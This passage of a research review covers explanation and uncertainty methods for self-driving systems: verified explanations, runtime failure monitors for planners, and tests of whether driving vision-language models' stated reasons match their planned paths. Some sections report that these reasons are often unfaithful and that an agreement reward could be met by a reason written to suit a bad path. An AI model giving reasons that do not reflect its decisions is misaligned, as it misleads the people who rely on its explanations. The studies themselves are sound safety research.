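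If a wider bound lets features fall by 0.8, the red light alone can lower the score by 2.4, so any set that guarantees a stop must include it. The optimal explanations then become the red light with either the brake lights or the wet road.

La Malfa and colleagues turn this into a test for bias. They bar the algorithm from using a protected feature in its explanation. If it then can't find a robust one, the decision depends on that feature. In one film review, every robust explanation included a person's name. Falconmore suggests similar checks for cars, such as checking that a car uses the pixels of the traffic light when deciding whether to stop, and that it never uses another car's colour when deciding how to overtake. She did not run these checks on a driving model.

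### Proofs compared with random tests

The tests used small networks that classified film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. La Malfa and colleagues compared their explanations with those from Anchors, a popular method that picks out words and estimates how often the prediction stays the same when the other words change at random. On film reviews, the predictions of one type of network stayed the same 99.6% of the time on average, but according to the verifier, only 12.5% of the Anchors explanations were robust. For another type of network, the figures were 99.5% and 0%.

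A random test can therefore give a nearly perfect score even though a permitted change would reverse the decision. The guarantee for the simulated drives has the same limitation, because it covers the share of sampled conditions that are safe, not the worst case. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, though, because the verifier checked every point in a box around each word's numerical code, and many of those points don't correspond to any real word.

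The proofs also take a long time to compute. Falconmore reports average times of about 1, 6 and 59 minutes for bounds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on each number in a word's code. At the widest bound, the slowest cases seem to have taken nearly two hours, and she mentions a few inputs that still had no answer after 24 hours. Adding a quick search for counterexamples reduced the time, for example from 88 seconds to 9 for the two-word review "insanely hilarious!"

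The networks had at most about 20,000 parameters, and the longest texts had 100 words, each represented by five numbers, or 500 numbers per text. Even the shrunken camera images in the CARLA tests had 3,072 pixels. Falconmore chose text because the verifiers available at the time could not handle image classifiers.

How informative a proof is also depends on its bound on input changes. The smallest explanation is often the whole input when the bound is very wide, and can be empty when it is very narrow. For a camera, engineers would have to find a bound that covers changes like glare or a dirty lens. A bound that allows only small independent changes to each pixel would not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

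### Combining the two on reviews and traffic signs

Like other supporters of the pairing, Falconmore expects each signal to make up for what the other leaves out. She adds that if a model only slightly prefers one answer, even a robust explanation may make no sense to a person, and the person would not know why it doesn't.

Her method draws 100 networks from a Bayesian network's posterior and finds all the optimal explanations for each one that makes the prediction being explained. It then selects the explanation that is optimal for the most of these networks and reports the fraction as a probability. For the review "a fluid and mesmerizing sequence of images", the words "fluid" and "mesmerizing" were an optimal explanation for every network, so the probability was 1. The probability averaged 0.63 over 50 reviews. One of the lowest was 0.28, for an explanation that included the words "those"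 and "viewers".

The same concentration bound gives each probability a margin of error of about 0.14 at 95% confidence with 100 draws. The method may also understate how often an explanation guarantees the prediction. If "fluid" alone guarantees one network's prediction, then "fluid" and "mesmerizing" together also guarantee it, but the method doesn't count the pair because it isn't the minimal set.

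For handwritten digits and traffic signs, Falconmore used sets of pixels from three heatmap methods as explanations, so these explanations have no proofs. When she kept only pixels above a fixed score, the networks rarely agreed on exactly the same set, and the probabilities were very low. The probabilities rose considerably when she accepted any set with a high enough total score. They therefore depend heavily on what counts as the same explanation, and an engineer could not compare them across methods.

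The traffic signs are the closest this combination comes to driving, but recognizing a sign in a single image is much simpler than steering. The film reviews in her main table of results also don't show whether a low probability indicates a mistake, because the network classified all of them correctly. The heatmap version needs no verifier, so engineers could try it on the CARLA controller and check whether the networks' explanations diverge before a collision, and whether they do so even when decision confidence stays high.

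## Motion planners, monitored by two signals instead of one

Two recent papers examine whether a second signal helps a monitor catch a motion planner's failures, and their results seem to disagree. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a check for unfamiliar scenes with a check for uncertain decisions and reports a recall of about 91%. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, by Nikhil Advani and colleagues, found no clear gain from adding a network's internal signals to its outputs. Neither paper tests an explanation in the ordinary sense, because none of these signals shows a person what a decision was based on. The papers are therefore relevant to pairing uncertainty estimates with explanations only by analogy, as evidence about when a second signal helps.

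The planners in *REDOUBT* start from a description of the scene rather than camera images. The description lists the car's own state, the other road users, fixed objects and the map. A network called an encoder compresses it into a list of numbers, the latent representation. The planner uses these numbers to produce several candidate paths, each with a score, and chooses the highest-scoring one that respects the traffic constraints. Wang and colleagues' monitor uses the latent representation and the scores, so engineers can add it to a finished planner without retraining the planner. The monitor takes 3 to 11 milliseconds per decision.

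### Checking for an unfamiliar scene

The familiarity check estimates how common a scene's latent representation is among those from training. It uses flow matching, a technique from generative AI that learns to move random points step by step until they are distributed like real data. It works as follows:

1. Engineers choose a starting distribution with a density they can calculate. Wang and colleagues use a mixture of bell curves, because the representations form several clusters.
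2. They pair points from this distribution with the representations of training scenes, and pick intermediate points on the way from one to the other.
3. They train a network to predict the velocity at each intermediate point, which is the direction and speed of travel towards the training scene.
4. For a new scene, the monitor starts at the scene's representation and follows the velocities backwards to a starting point.
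5. It calculates the density at that starting point and corrects it for how far the flow spreads neighbouring points apart.

If z₁ is the scene's representation, z₀ the starting point and u the velocity, then:

log p₁(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u(zₜ) dt

The integral adds up the divergence ∇·u, which is positive where the flow pushes points apart and so lowers the density.

Suppose the representation is a single number, the starting distribution is a standard bell curve, and the flow doubles every point's distance from zero. A scene at 1 then traces back to 0.5, and a scene at 4 to 2. The log densities there are −1.04 and −2.92. Doubling all distances halves the density, so the correction subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, from both, leaving −1.74 and −3.61. The scene at 4 is therefore about 6.5 times less likely than the scene at 1.

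A low likelihood suggests that the planner has learned little from similar scenes, so this check is closely related to epistemic uncertainty.

### Checking for an uncertain decision

What Wang and colleagues call decision uncertainty is mainly a forecast of trouble. A small network predicts whether the planned path will lead to a collision or take the car off the road. Planners are trained without feedback from real or simulated crashes, so there are no recorded violations for this network to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore grade the planned paths by geometry:

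1. They cover the car's outline with circles of radius R.
2. At each step along the path, they measure the distance d from each circle to the nearest obstacle or road edge. It is negative if the circle's centre is already past that edge.
3. If d is less than R, the circle receives a penalty. The penalty is e^(R−d) − 1 for obstacles and R − d for road edges.
4. They add up the penalties for all the circles and average the total over the path. The result is the violation energy.
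5. They label a path as risky if its energy exceeds a threshold, and train the small network to predict the label.

A circle with a radius of 1 metre gets a penalty of 0.82 if its centre is 0.4 metres from a parked car, and 0.6 if its centre is that far from the road edge. If the centre is 0.5 metres inside the car's outline or beyond the road edge, the penalties are 3.48 and 1.5 respectively. The obstacle penalty rises faster because hitting something is usually worse than going slightly over the edge of the road.

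The monitor combines this forecast with a measure of the planner's confidence. If pᵢ is the score of candidate path i, the measure is:

Eₚ = log Σ exp(pᵢ)

Wang and colleagues describe the pᵢ as probabilities but say they avoid normalized probabilities, so the pᵢ are probably raw scores. Three paths with scores of 5, 1 and 1 give an Eₚ of 5.04, and three paths that each score 2 give 3.10. But three paths that each score 5 give 6.10, the highest of the three results. A high Eₚ therefore shows that the planner rates at least one path highly, but not that it rates one path above the others. A planner that gives equally high scores to passing an obstacle on the left and on the right could look very confident by this measure.

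The final risk score is a weighted average of the predicted risk and Eₚ. The printed formula adds risk and confidence, although one should fall as the other rises, so the software presumably reverses one of them. The familiarity score is a weighted average of the log-likelihood and the same Eₚ. Because both checks use Eₚ and the same network, they are more likely to miss the same failures.

### Four combinations, and the two that earlier methods overlooked

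The monitor accepts a decision only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain:

| Scene | Decision | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Certain | Safe | Driving straight through an intersection |
| Familiar | Uncertain | Unsafe | Turning left in dense traffic |
| Unfamiliar | Certain | Unsafe | Turning across traffic without a protected signal |
| Unfamiliar | Uncertain | Unsafe | Driving through a drop-off area without stopping |

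Wang and colleagues say that earlier methods did not cover the two middle rows. A monitor that only inspects the input accepts the left turn because the planner was trained on such turns, but in their example the planned path and the alternatives all led to a collision with surrounding vehicles. A monitor that only inspects the output accepts the turn across traffic because the planner assigns its path high confidence. They describe the planner as overconfident in that example but report no crash. In the drop-off area, the planned path left the drivable area.

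The claim to have found something overlooked holds for motion planning, but similar work already existed. Advani and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Wiederer and colleagues added a novelty detector and an error predictor to a network that forecasts road users' movements. The novelty detector was good at spotting new scenes, while the error predictor was better at predicting mistakes.

### AUROC, and what each check achieves alone

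Both papers report most of their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case, so a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

Suppose three failures have risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four safe cases have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 ways to pair a failure with a safe case. The failure at 0.9 outscores all four safe cases, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.3 outscores two. The failure has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

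Wang and colleagues used nuPlan, a driving dataset with 73 labelled types of scenario. They treated the more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. Four planners trained on 300,000 scenes of the familiar types, and the tests used 19,685 scenes of both kinds. In the most realistic tests, the planner drove in a simulator and the other road users reacted to it. These are the averages for the four planners:

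| What the monitor has to detect | *REDOUBT* | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar type of scene | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| A collision that was the car's fault | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Leaving the drivable area | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Each check had a higher AUROC than the methods it was compared with, although for collisions and leaving the road the simulator comparison included only one other method. But an AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that are unusable on the road. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, the familiarity check detected only 39% of the unfamiliar ones. To catch 95% of the collisions, the decision check had to flag 58% of the scenes without a collision.

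When Wang and colleagues added Eₚ to the flow-matching score, its AUROC for unfamiliar scenes rose from 0.81 to 0.82 with reactive traffic and from 0.78 to 0.83 with non-reactive traffic. Most of the non-reactive gain came from one planner, PlanTF, whose AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the other three gained between 0.003 and 0.033. The paper reports no confidence intervals for these gains, so the smallest ones could be noise.

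### What the two checks catch together

With reactive traffic, *REDOUBT*'s combined monitor had a recall of 90.5%, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two single-signal monitors. Those two monitors are rival methods, not the two halves of *REDOUBT* tested separately. Some of the improvement must therefore come from better components, and these figures don't show how much comes from having two of them.

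The definition of an unsafe case also favours the familiarity check. Wang and colleagues count every scene of an unfamiliar type as unsafe, even if the car drove through it without trouble, so a detector of unfamiliar scenes will catch many unsafe cases by definition. They argue that such scenes remain hazardous, which is reasonable as a policy, but it means that recall doesn't measure the share of real failures the check catches.

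They break the 90.5% down by category:

| Category | Share of all unsafe cases |
|---|---|
| Familiar and uncertain | 1.2% |
| Unfamiliar and certain | 10.7% |
| Unfamiliar and uncertain | 78.6% |

According to the text, "uncertain" means that the car actually committed a driving violation. If so, 88% of the unfamiliar scenes that the monitor caught ended in a violation, while familiar scenes produced hardly any. That contrast is surprisingly sharp, so the categories may instead record which alarms went off. In that case, the familiarity check alone caught 89.4% of the unsafe cases, the decision check alone caught 79.8%, and using both caught 1.2 points more than the familiarity check alone.

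If the text is right, the decision check may also have caught some unfamiliar scenes that the familiarity check missed, but the published figures don't show how many. Familiar scenes with uncertain decisions, such as the left turn, still make up only about one in 78 of the cases caught. The 10.7% in the middle row would be scenes without a violation.

Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the combined monitor. They acknowledge that it may flag more scenes than existing methods and that developers will have to balance sensitivity against false alarms. They suggest using its output as supplementary information. The results for each check alone suggest that a recall of 90% would bring many false alarms.

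### A similar pair on robot arms

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) also combines a check for unfamiliar observations with a check for uncertain actions, and its experiment on robots that handle objects shows how much the false alarms can matter. The robots sorted and stacked blocks, pushed a T-shaped object into place, folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. Only a task that the robot didn't complete counted as a failure, so an unfamiliar scene that it handled well did not.

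They tested each check alone and then both together. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. The observation check scored 0.67, the action check 0.74 and the pair 0.78. On the chair, each check scored 0.80 and the pair 0.96, but on stacking and on the T-shaped object the pair did no better than the action check.

In the pair that scored 0.78, both checks had to raise an alarm. *REDOUBT* needs only one of its checks to object. Römer and colleagues compared the two rules:

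| Rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks must object | 92% | 35% |
| One is enough, same kind of threshold | 100% | 95% |
| One is enough, best kind of threshold | 93% | 57% |

The rule that one alarm is enough had almost the same recall but flagged 57% of successful runs instead of 35%. Römer and colleagues still see a use for it where a failure could injure someone. They chose the kind of threshold and the length of the time window that worked best on these same tasks, and a pair of signals has more settings to choose, so its lead of 0.04 may be somewhat overstated. Even so, this is a more direct test of two signals than the one in *REDOUBT*, because it compares the pair with each of its signals alone and uses actual failures, although it doesn't involve driving.

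### The audit's three questions

Many monitors use a network's internal activations, on the theory that they contain signs of difficulty that the final output hides. Advani and colleagues ask three questions about such monitors:

1. Do errors become more common when the internal representation is unlike those from training?
2. Can a small network that has seen examples of failures learn to predict them from the internal representation?
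3. Does the internal representation still help when the monitor already has the system's outputs and other information that is easy to obtain?

Only the last is about added value. An internal representation might predict failures well because it reflects that the car is entering a bend at high speed. In that case, it would give no new information to a monitor that already has the speed and the planned path.

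### LaneSegNet, a network that draws the lanes

LaneSegNet uses images from seven cameras, which together cover 360 degrees around the car, to map the nearby lanes (*Optimizing LaneSegNet for Real-Time Lane Topology Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). The map consists of lane segments. *ImagineMap* (2024), which builds on LaneSegNet, describes each segment as a centreline with a left and a right boundary, all stored as evenly spaced points.

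Advani and colleagues measured errors with the Chamfer distance, which takes the distance from each point on a predicted line to the nearest point on the true line, does the same in the other direction, and averages the results. They matched each predicted lane within 25 metres of the car to a true one and counted a frame as a failure if the average distance was over half a metre. The measure covers only matched lanes, so a lane that the network left out completely would not count as a failure.

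The results on 4,439 frames were:

| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| How unusual the internal features are | 0.729 |
| Internal features, with training on failures | 0.780 |
| The predicted lanes only | 0.825 |
| The predicted lanes and the internal features | 0.811 |

Unusual features therefore do go with worse maps, and training on failures makes the features more informative. But a monitor that uses only the finished map does better than either approach. It uses 167 measurements, such as the lengths and curvature of the lanes, how consistent their widths are and whether the same lane appears twice. Two nearly identical lanes on top of each other can be recognized as an error without access to the network that produced the map.

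Adding the internal features lowered the AUROC by 0.0135. To check whether this drop was due to chance, Advani and colleagues resampled the recordings 2,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from −0.035 to 0.008, so the features may have slightly lowered the AUROC, slightly raised it or had no effect. Averaged over five training runs with different random starts, adding the features raised the AUROC by 0.006, but this interval also includes zero.

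They also tried training the two monitors separately and combining their scores. This raised the AUROC by 0.007, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.015. The small gain may be real, but it would make little practical difference. If engineers discarded the 20% of maps with the highest risk scores, 32.86% of the remaining maps would be failures with the output monitor and 32.78% with the combination.

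### VAD, and the worry about circularity

VAD is an end-to-end planner. According to *PRISM* (2026), it converts camera images into a view from above, picks out lanes, road boundaries and other road users, and relates them to the car's own position to produce a series of waypoints. Advani and colleagues used six waypoints covering the next three seconds. They first defined a failure as a planned path that averaged more than 2 metres from the recorded human driver's path.

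A monitor that used the 512 numbers in VAD's internal planning features had an AUROC of 0.868. A monitor that used only 24 numbers, which gave the car's state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the coordinates of the planned path, reached 0.924. With all 536 numbers, the AUROC was 0.917.

The apparent value of the internal features in a test like this depends on the baseline. When Advani and colleagues also counted predicted collisions as failures, the internal features scored 0.844, higher than the planned path and command (0.815) or the car's state and command (0.753), but lower than path, state and command together (0.900).

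The 0.924 is problematic, however, because the researchers calculate the failure label from the planned path, which is also an input to the monitor. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h with a clear command to go straight, and the plan has it stop within two seconds, the human driver probably did something else. The monitor can therefore learn to recognize odd plans without learning anything about danger. Such a test would favour the planned path over the internal features from the start.

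Advani and colleagues met this worry by repeating the test with other definitions of failure. Two of them depend on facts that the 24-number monitor doesn't have, namely where other road users will be and where the road ends:

| Definition of failure | Internal features | State, command and path | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 m from the human path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
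| Over 1 m to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading differs by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not listed |
| Touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internal features never gave a statistically clear improvement. The road boundary is the most convincing case, because the 24-number monitor did better than the internal features even though it has no map. The test is still partly circular, since whether a path touches the boundary depends partly on the path, but it also depends on where the boundary is, which the monitor isn't given.

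The result for road users is weaker evidence. The two monitors score almost the same, 0.705 and 0.703, but they could still catch different failures, and the results table doesn't give a score for the two combined. The omission matters most here because this definition is the closest to an actual collision.

The high scores for heading are partly misleading. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor given only the driving command scored 0.795 by separating turns from straight driving. On sharp curves, where most heading errors occur, every monitor did little better than guessing. Tests of a heatmap or an ensemble as an alarm could have the same problem, because a signal that only detects bends will seem to predict failures.

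It is also odd that more information led to lower scores, because VAD calculates its path from the planning features, so they should contain everything about the path and more. A small monitor probably cannot easily separate the useful part of the 512 numbers from the noise, and fits some of the noise instead. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate monitor might do better. On LaneSegNet, they also trained a monitor to correct the output monitor's errors using the internal features, but it produced no clear gain.

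### Whether the two papers conflict

*REDOUBT* and the audit conflict less than their headline results suggest, because they measured different things. *REDOUBT* tested whether its familiarity check could recognize that a scene belongs to a rare type, while the audit tested whether a signal could predict that a plan or a map would be wrong. A signal can be good at one and useless for the other. Advani and colleagues also tried novelty scores on VAD, using its camera features and its view from above, and got AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526, no better than guessing. But their test drives did not deliberately include types of scene that VAD had never trained on, so there may have been little novelty to detect. Their novelty score was also simpler than flow matching.

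The baselines also differ. Wang and colleagues compared their monitor with other ways of measuring unfamiliarity or confidence, but not with a simple monitor of the car's speed and planned path, which is the obvious gap after the audit. The decision check in *REDOUBT* predicts whether a planned path will come too close to something. A monitor given that path and the positions of nearby objects might do this just as well by direct calculation.

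However, the evidence in *REDOUBT* comes from planners that drove in a simulator, where one bad decision affects the next. The audit compared each VAD plan with a recording, without having the car carry it out. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the same kind of limited, recorded evidence for VAD itself. A plan 2 metres from the human driver's path may also be safe. Most of the disagreement was about timing. After three seconds, 79% of the plans were over a metre ahead of or behind the human driver, but only 32% were over a metre to one side.

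Yang and colleagues found that heatmap statistics gave a large gain over a weak baseline of facts about the scene. The audit's stronger baseline for VAD, which uses the car's state, the command and the planned path, already reaches 0.82 for boundary contact and 0.70 for close passes. Heatmap statistics might add much less to this baseline, or they might add most in close passes, where there is still plenty of room for improvement.

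Wang and colleagues have released their code, so others could rerun the simulated drives and count only collisions and departures from the road as failures. They could then measure what each check adds to a monitor that already has the car's state and planned path.

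## Driving models that state their reasons in words

A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes text, so unlike the monitors for motion planners, it can give a reason in a sentence. Some versions for cars also output a planned path. The sentences are easy to read, but they may not be faithful to how the model reached its decision. Researchers tested this in several ways in 2025 and 2026, mostly on one family of models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo. One team also measured whether a mismatch between the sentence and the path can serve as an alarm. That alarm uses no uncertainty estimate, so the team tested only the use of explanations, not their pairing with uncertainty estimates.

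### How a model produces a reason and a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first of these models with written reasons. The later Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters and plans 6.4 seconds ahead. In outline, such a model works as follows:

1. It converts the camera images and the car's recent motion into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words.
2. It generates the reason one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token depends on the images and on the tokens before it.
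3. A decoder generates the path, with access to both the images and the finished reason.

NVIDIA's researchers trained the model on reasons that people and software had labelled together, each linking a decision to its causes in the scene. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well, to reward good reasons, good paths and agreement between the two.

The model generates the words before the path, so they can affect it, unlike in a network that picks its reasons from a fixed list alongside the action. But the decoder also receives the images and can plan from them alone. If the path resembles a human driver's and the sentence resembles the label, training won't correct a decoder that ignores the sentence. Rewarding agreement between the path and the sentence doesn't rule this out, since they can agree because both fit the same image.

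### Fluent answers without an image

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations depend on what the camera shows. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about traffic. They tested 12 vision-language models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, motion blur or a camera failure, and no image. Without an image, the models still often gave plausible answers, and their scores were close to those with clean images.

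Some of this came from the data. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next move, so a model could do well by always choosing it. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench. They also found that the usual scoring methods, which compare an answer's wording with a reference or have a GPT model grade the answer, often failed to detect invented answers. Real traffic is probably harder than their benchmark, because they preferred questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single image.

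The models mentioned the corruption only when asked about it directly. A blank image is an extreme out-of-distribution input, so a good uncertainty alarm should go off however fluent the model's text is. This supports pairing uncertainty estimates with explanations, but DriveBench scores only the answers, and the models it tested did not drive. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a follow-up benchmark, USB, which applies 20 kinds of disturbance to scenes from unstructured roads and evaluates both the decisions and the reasoning.

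### Whether the path depends on the reason

One way to test whether stated reasons help a model drive is to remove them. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) hid the words from the path decoder in Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, and cut the reasoning short in two other models, AutoVLA and OneVL. Planning improved slightly in both Alpamayo models and AutoVLA, and worsened slightly in OneVL. The reasons were therefore not helping the Alpamayo models drive.

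*Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) measured how well Alpamayo's stated reasons predict its planned paths. A separate language model read the reasons for 1,181 clips, without any images, and predicted whether each planned path came to a stop. It was right for 84.3% of the clips, while predicting "no stop" every time would have been right for 75.5%. In 36.9% of the clips, the same reason also appeared with the opposite outcome.

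The same researchers found the direction in which a small change to the network's activations moves the path most, and measured how much of it lies in the part of the network's working memory that holds the sentence. The component in that part had, on average, 1.87% of the direction's full length for Alpamayo and 5.28% for another model, InstructVLA. Because the component is perpendicular to the rest, removing 5.28% leaves √(1 − 0.0528²), or about 99.9%, of the length. This measure covers only small changes, and replacing a whole sentence could have a larger effect.

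There is some evidence that a model's written reasons influence its driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes two relevant studies. In VLADriveBench, a study in the CARLA simulator, intervening on the written reasons changed the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION. In the other study, Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor input to Alpamayo-R1 and found that its path changed 5.3 times as much when the written reason also changed as when it did not. This is weaker evidence, because a severe disturbance could change both the reason and the path without either affecting the other. Both results are compatible with the removal test, since a written reason can influence the path without improving it.

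Sometimes a model's stated reason clearly does not influence its planned path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) gives an example in which researchers altered the image shown to Alpamayo 1.5. The model's stated reason changed from moving right because a stopped truck blocked the left of the lane to moving left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same.

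Training a model to drive may also make it worse at reasoning about causes. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo scored 18 to 47 percentage points lower on causal questions about driving than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model it is based on.

### When a heatmap and a sentence don't match

A model's written explanation can also conflict with its heatmap. In *FSDAM*, Hamid, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 90 examples to predict a heatmap of where a human driver would look and explain why in words. Separate parts of the network produce the heatmap and the text.

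In three of the six published examples of failures, the heatmap highlighted the wrong thing or too many things at once, such as an object on the dashboard during a turn. In the other three, the heatmap and the text each looked reasonable but supported different reasons. In one scene, the text referred to the traffic signal and surrounding vehicles, but the heatmap centred on the vehicle ahead and the road. Someone who saw only the heatmap or only the text would probably have accepted it.

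Three experienced drivers rated 30 of the model's explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.53 for how well the text fitted the visible scene and 3.90 for whether the cause was correct. Ratings like these measure plausibility and could easily miss a mismatch between the text and the heatmap. Hamid and colleagues did not count how often mismatches occurred or test whether they could serve as a warning. Their heatmap predicts where a person would look, not what a driving network relied on, so the examples apply to driving decisions only by analogy.

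### Disagreement as an alarm

Yu and colleagues tested whether disagreement between a model's stated reason and its path could serve as a warning sign. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives and collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths. Before looking at the paths, they judged whether each reason was true of the scene, safe to follow and logically coherent. Fifty reasons failed, 43 of them at least partly because they did not fit the scene. One cited a vehicle directly ahead that was in the next lane.

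They then compared the paths with the 100 usable reasons. Their published figures imply these counts:

| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Path does not match the reason | 7 | 19 |
| Path matches the reason | 2 | 72 |

An alarm that went off at every mismatch would therefore catch 7 of the 9 unsafe cases (78% recall) and go off falsely in 19 of the 91 safe ones (21%). If mismatches were unrelated to safety, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 times, assuming the pairs are independent. In a separate, hand-picked set of hazardous scenes, 10 of the 15 unsafe paths did not match their reasons.

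People made these judgements, but a car would need software to make them. Yu and colleagues had a language model compare the reason with the path. Given only the path's coordinates, the model could mistake following a curve for changing lanes, so their best version also describes the path relative to the lane. This raised the F1 score for detecting mismatches from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the language model used. The software caught most of the unsafe mismatches, but false alarms were common. Yu and colleagues conclude that the check is not a complete safety monitor.

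I think this is the most useful evidence that written reasons can help catch failures, but nine unsafe paths are very few. The test also relied on people to discard a third of the reasons, which nobody could do while the car is driving. Only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes were usable, compared with 61 of 75 for keeping the lane, even though lane changes are where a car would most need the check. And if the same sentence can accompany both stopping and driving on, the alarm may not go off in either case.

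This kind of alarm doesn't need faithful reasons. If the sentence completely determined the path, the two would never disagree and the alarm would never go off. A sentence that the model generates somewhat independently of the path is more useful as a check but explains the path less well, so developers who want one sentence to serve both purposes face a trade-off.

Training can also make disagreement between a model's outputs a weaker warning of error. Alpamayo-R1's reward for agreement between its stated reason and its path should reduce mismatches, but a model could earn it by writing a reason that suits a bad path. Yu and colleagues mention a study in which reinforcement learning often improved the paths of Alpamayo models while the reasons stayed the same or got worse. FSDAM's training likewise pushes its heatmap towards the text. With either model, developers would need to check that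 fewer disagreements also meant fewer errors.

The table also doesn't show whether an uncertainty alarm would have caught the same seven unsafe paths. Researchers could generate ten paths for each scene and measure how far they spread. If the spread was small in those seven cases, the written reasons would have provided information that the alarm lacked.

### Estimating a language model's uncertainty

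A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and engineers can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Beep*, did this with a version of Cosmos-Reason2 that served as a rival to their own collision predictor. They asked whether a collision was coming, with A and B as the possible answers. If ℓ is the logarithm of a token's probability, the estimated probability of answer A is:

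p = e^ℓA / (e^ℓA + e^ℓB)

With log-probabilities of −0.4 for A and −1.8 for B, p is about 0.80.

These figures can be badly calibrated. Before fine-tuning, the model's scores for collisions peaked at about 0.53, while other clips scored below 0.003. The alarm threshold of 0.75 that Goldshmidt and colleagues use for their own predictor would have missed nearly all collisions. Fine-tuning made the model better at detecting collisions, but Goldshmidt and colleagues report no calibration error for the fine-tuned model.

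Token probabilities are harder to interpret for a whole sentence. The model splits probability between "a truck blocks the lane" and "a lorry is in the way", which mean the same thing, so each sentence can have a low probability even when the model assigns a high total probability to their shared meaning.

Repeated sampling avoids some of this problem. Engineers generate several answers to the same input and check how many agree in meaning, or how far the paths spread. Goldshmidt and colleagues used a simple form of this with Google's Gemini, whose token probabilities they could not obtain. They asked for a collision probability at three temperatures (settings that control how random the output is) and averaged the answers to steady the score, but they did not use the spread to measure uncertainty.

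How much the model's reasons vary depends on the sampling temperature. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* reports that raising the temperature for only the reasons reduced the agreement between reasons and actions much more than the quality of the driving plans. Varied reasons therefore don't necessarily mean that the model is unsure where to drive.

Conformal prediction turns any such score into a set of answers with a guaranteed rate of success. Here is how it could work for a model that chooses between four actions, with a target of 90%:

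1. Engineers collect 99 scenes that the model did not train on, each with a known correct action.
2. For each scene, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A large value means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the values and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. In a new scene, they keep every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

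If the model assigns 0.60 to driving on, 0.30 to stopping, 0.07 to going left and 0.03 to going right, the set contains driving on and stopping. The car could slow down or request help when the set contains two conflicting actions. The set will include the correct action at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because step 3 measures how wrong they tend to be.

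Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average and for scenes like those the engineers collected. It also covers only the action, so the stated reason could still be false.

### Whether an answer would change the plan

A large model takes too long to run at every moment of a drive. An obvious solution is to run it only when a faster system is unsure, but some uncertainty has no effect on the plan. A car can drive past an unidentifiable object on the far pavement without ever identifying it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, propose a system called SIGMA, which estimates whether resolving an uncertainty would improve the plan before it calls a vision-language model in the cloud:

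1. A detector in the car gives each object a confidence score and flags those below 0.8 as possibly unknown.
2. The detector also estimates how far off each object's position might be, and the planner enlarges the object to cover most of the plausible positions.
3. The planner finds the best path around the enlarged objects. The path's cost rises with deviation from the intended route, with strong steering, braking or acceleration, and with abrupt changes in them.
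4. The system draws plausible exact positions for the objects at random and recalculates the best path and its cost for each draw.
5. It averages the savings to get the expected planning gain.

If J is the cost of the best path, then:

expected planning gain = average of (J with enlarged objects − J with exact positions) / J with enlarged objects

Suppose the cost with enlarged objects is 100, and four draws give costs of 100, 90, 60 and 50. The fractional savings are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.25. For the object on the far pavement, all four draws would cost 100 and the gain would be 0. The system subtracts a penalty for the call and the expected delay. It calls the cloud only if the remainder exceeds a threshold and the answer should arrive before the car reaches the object.

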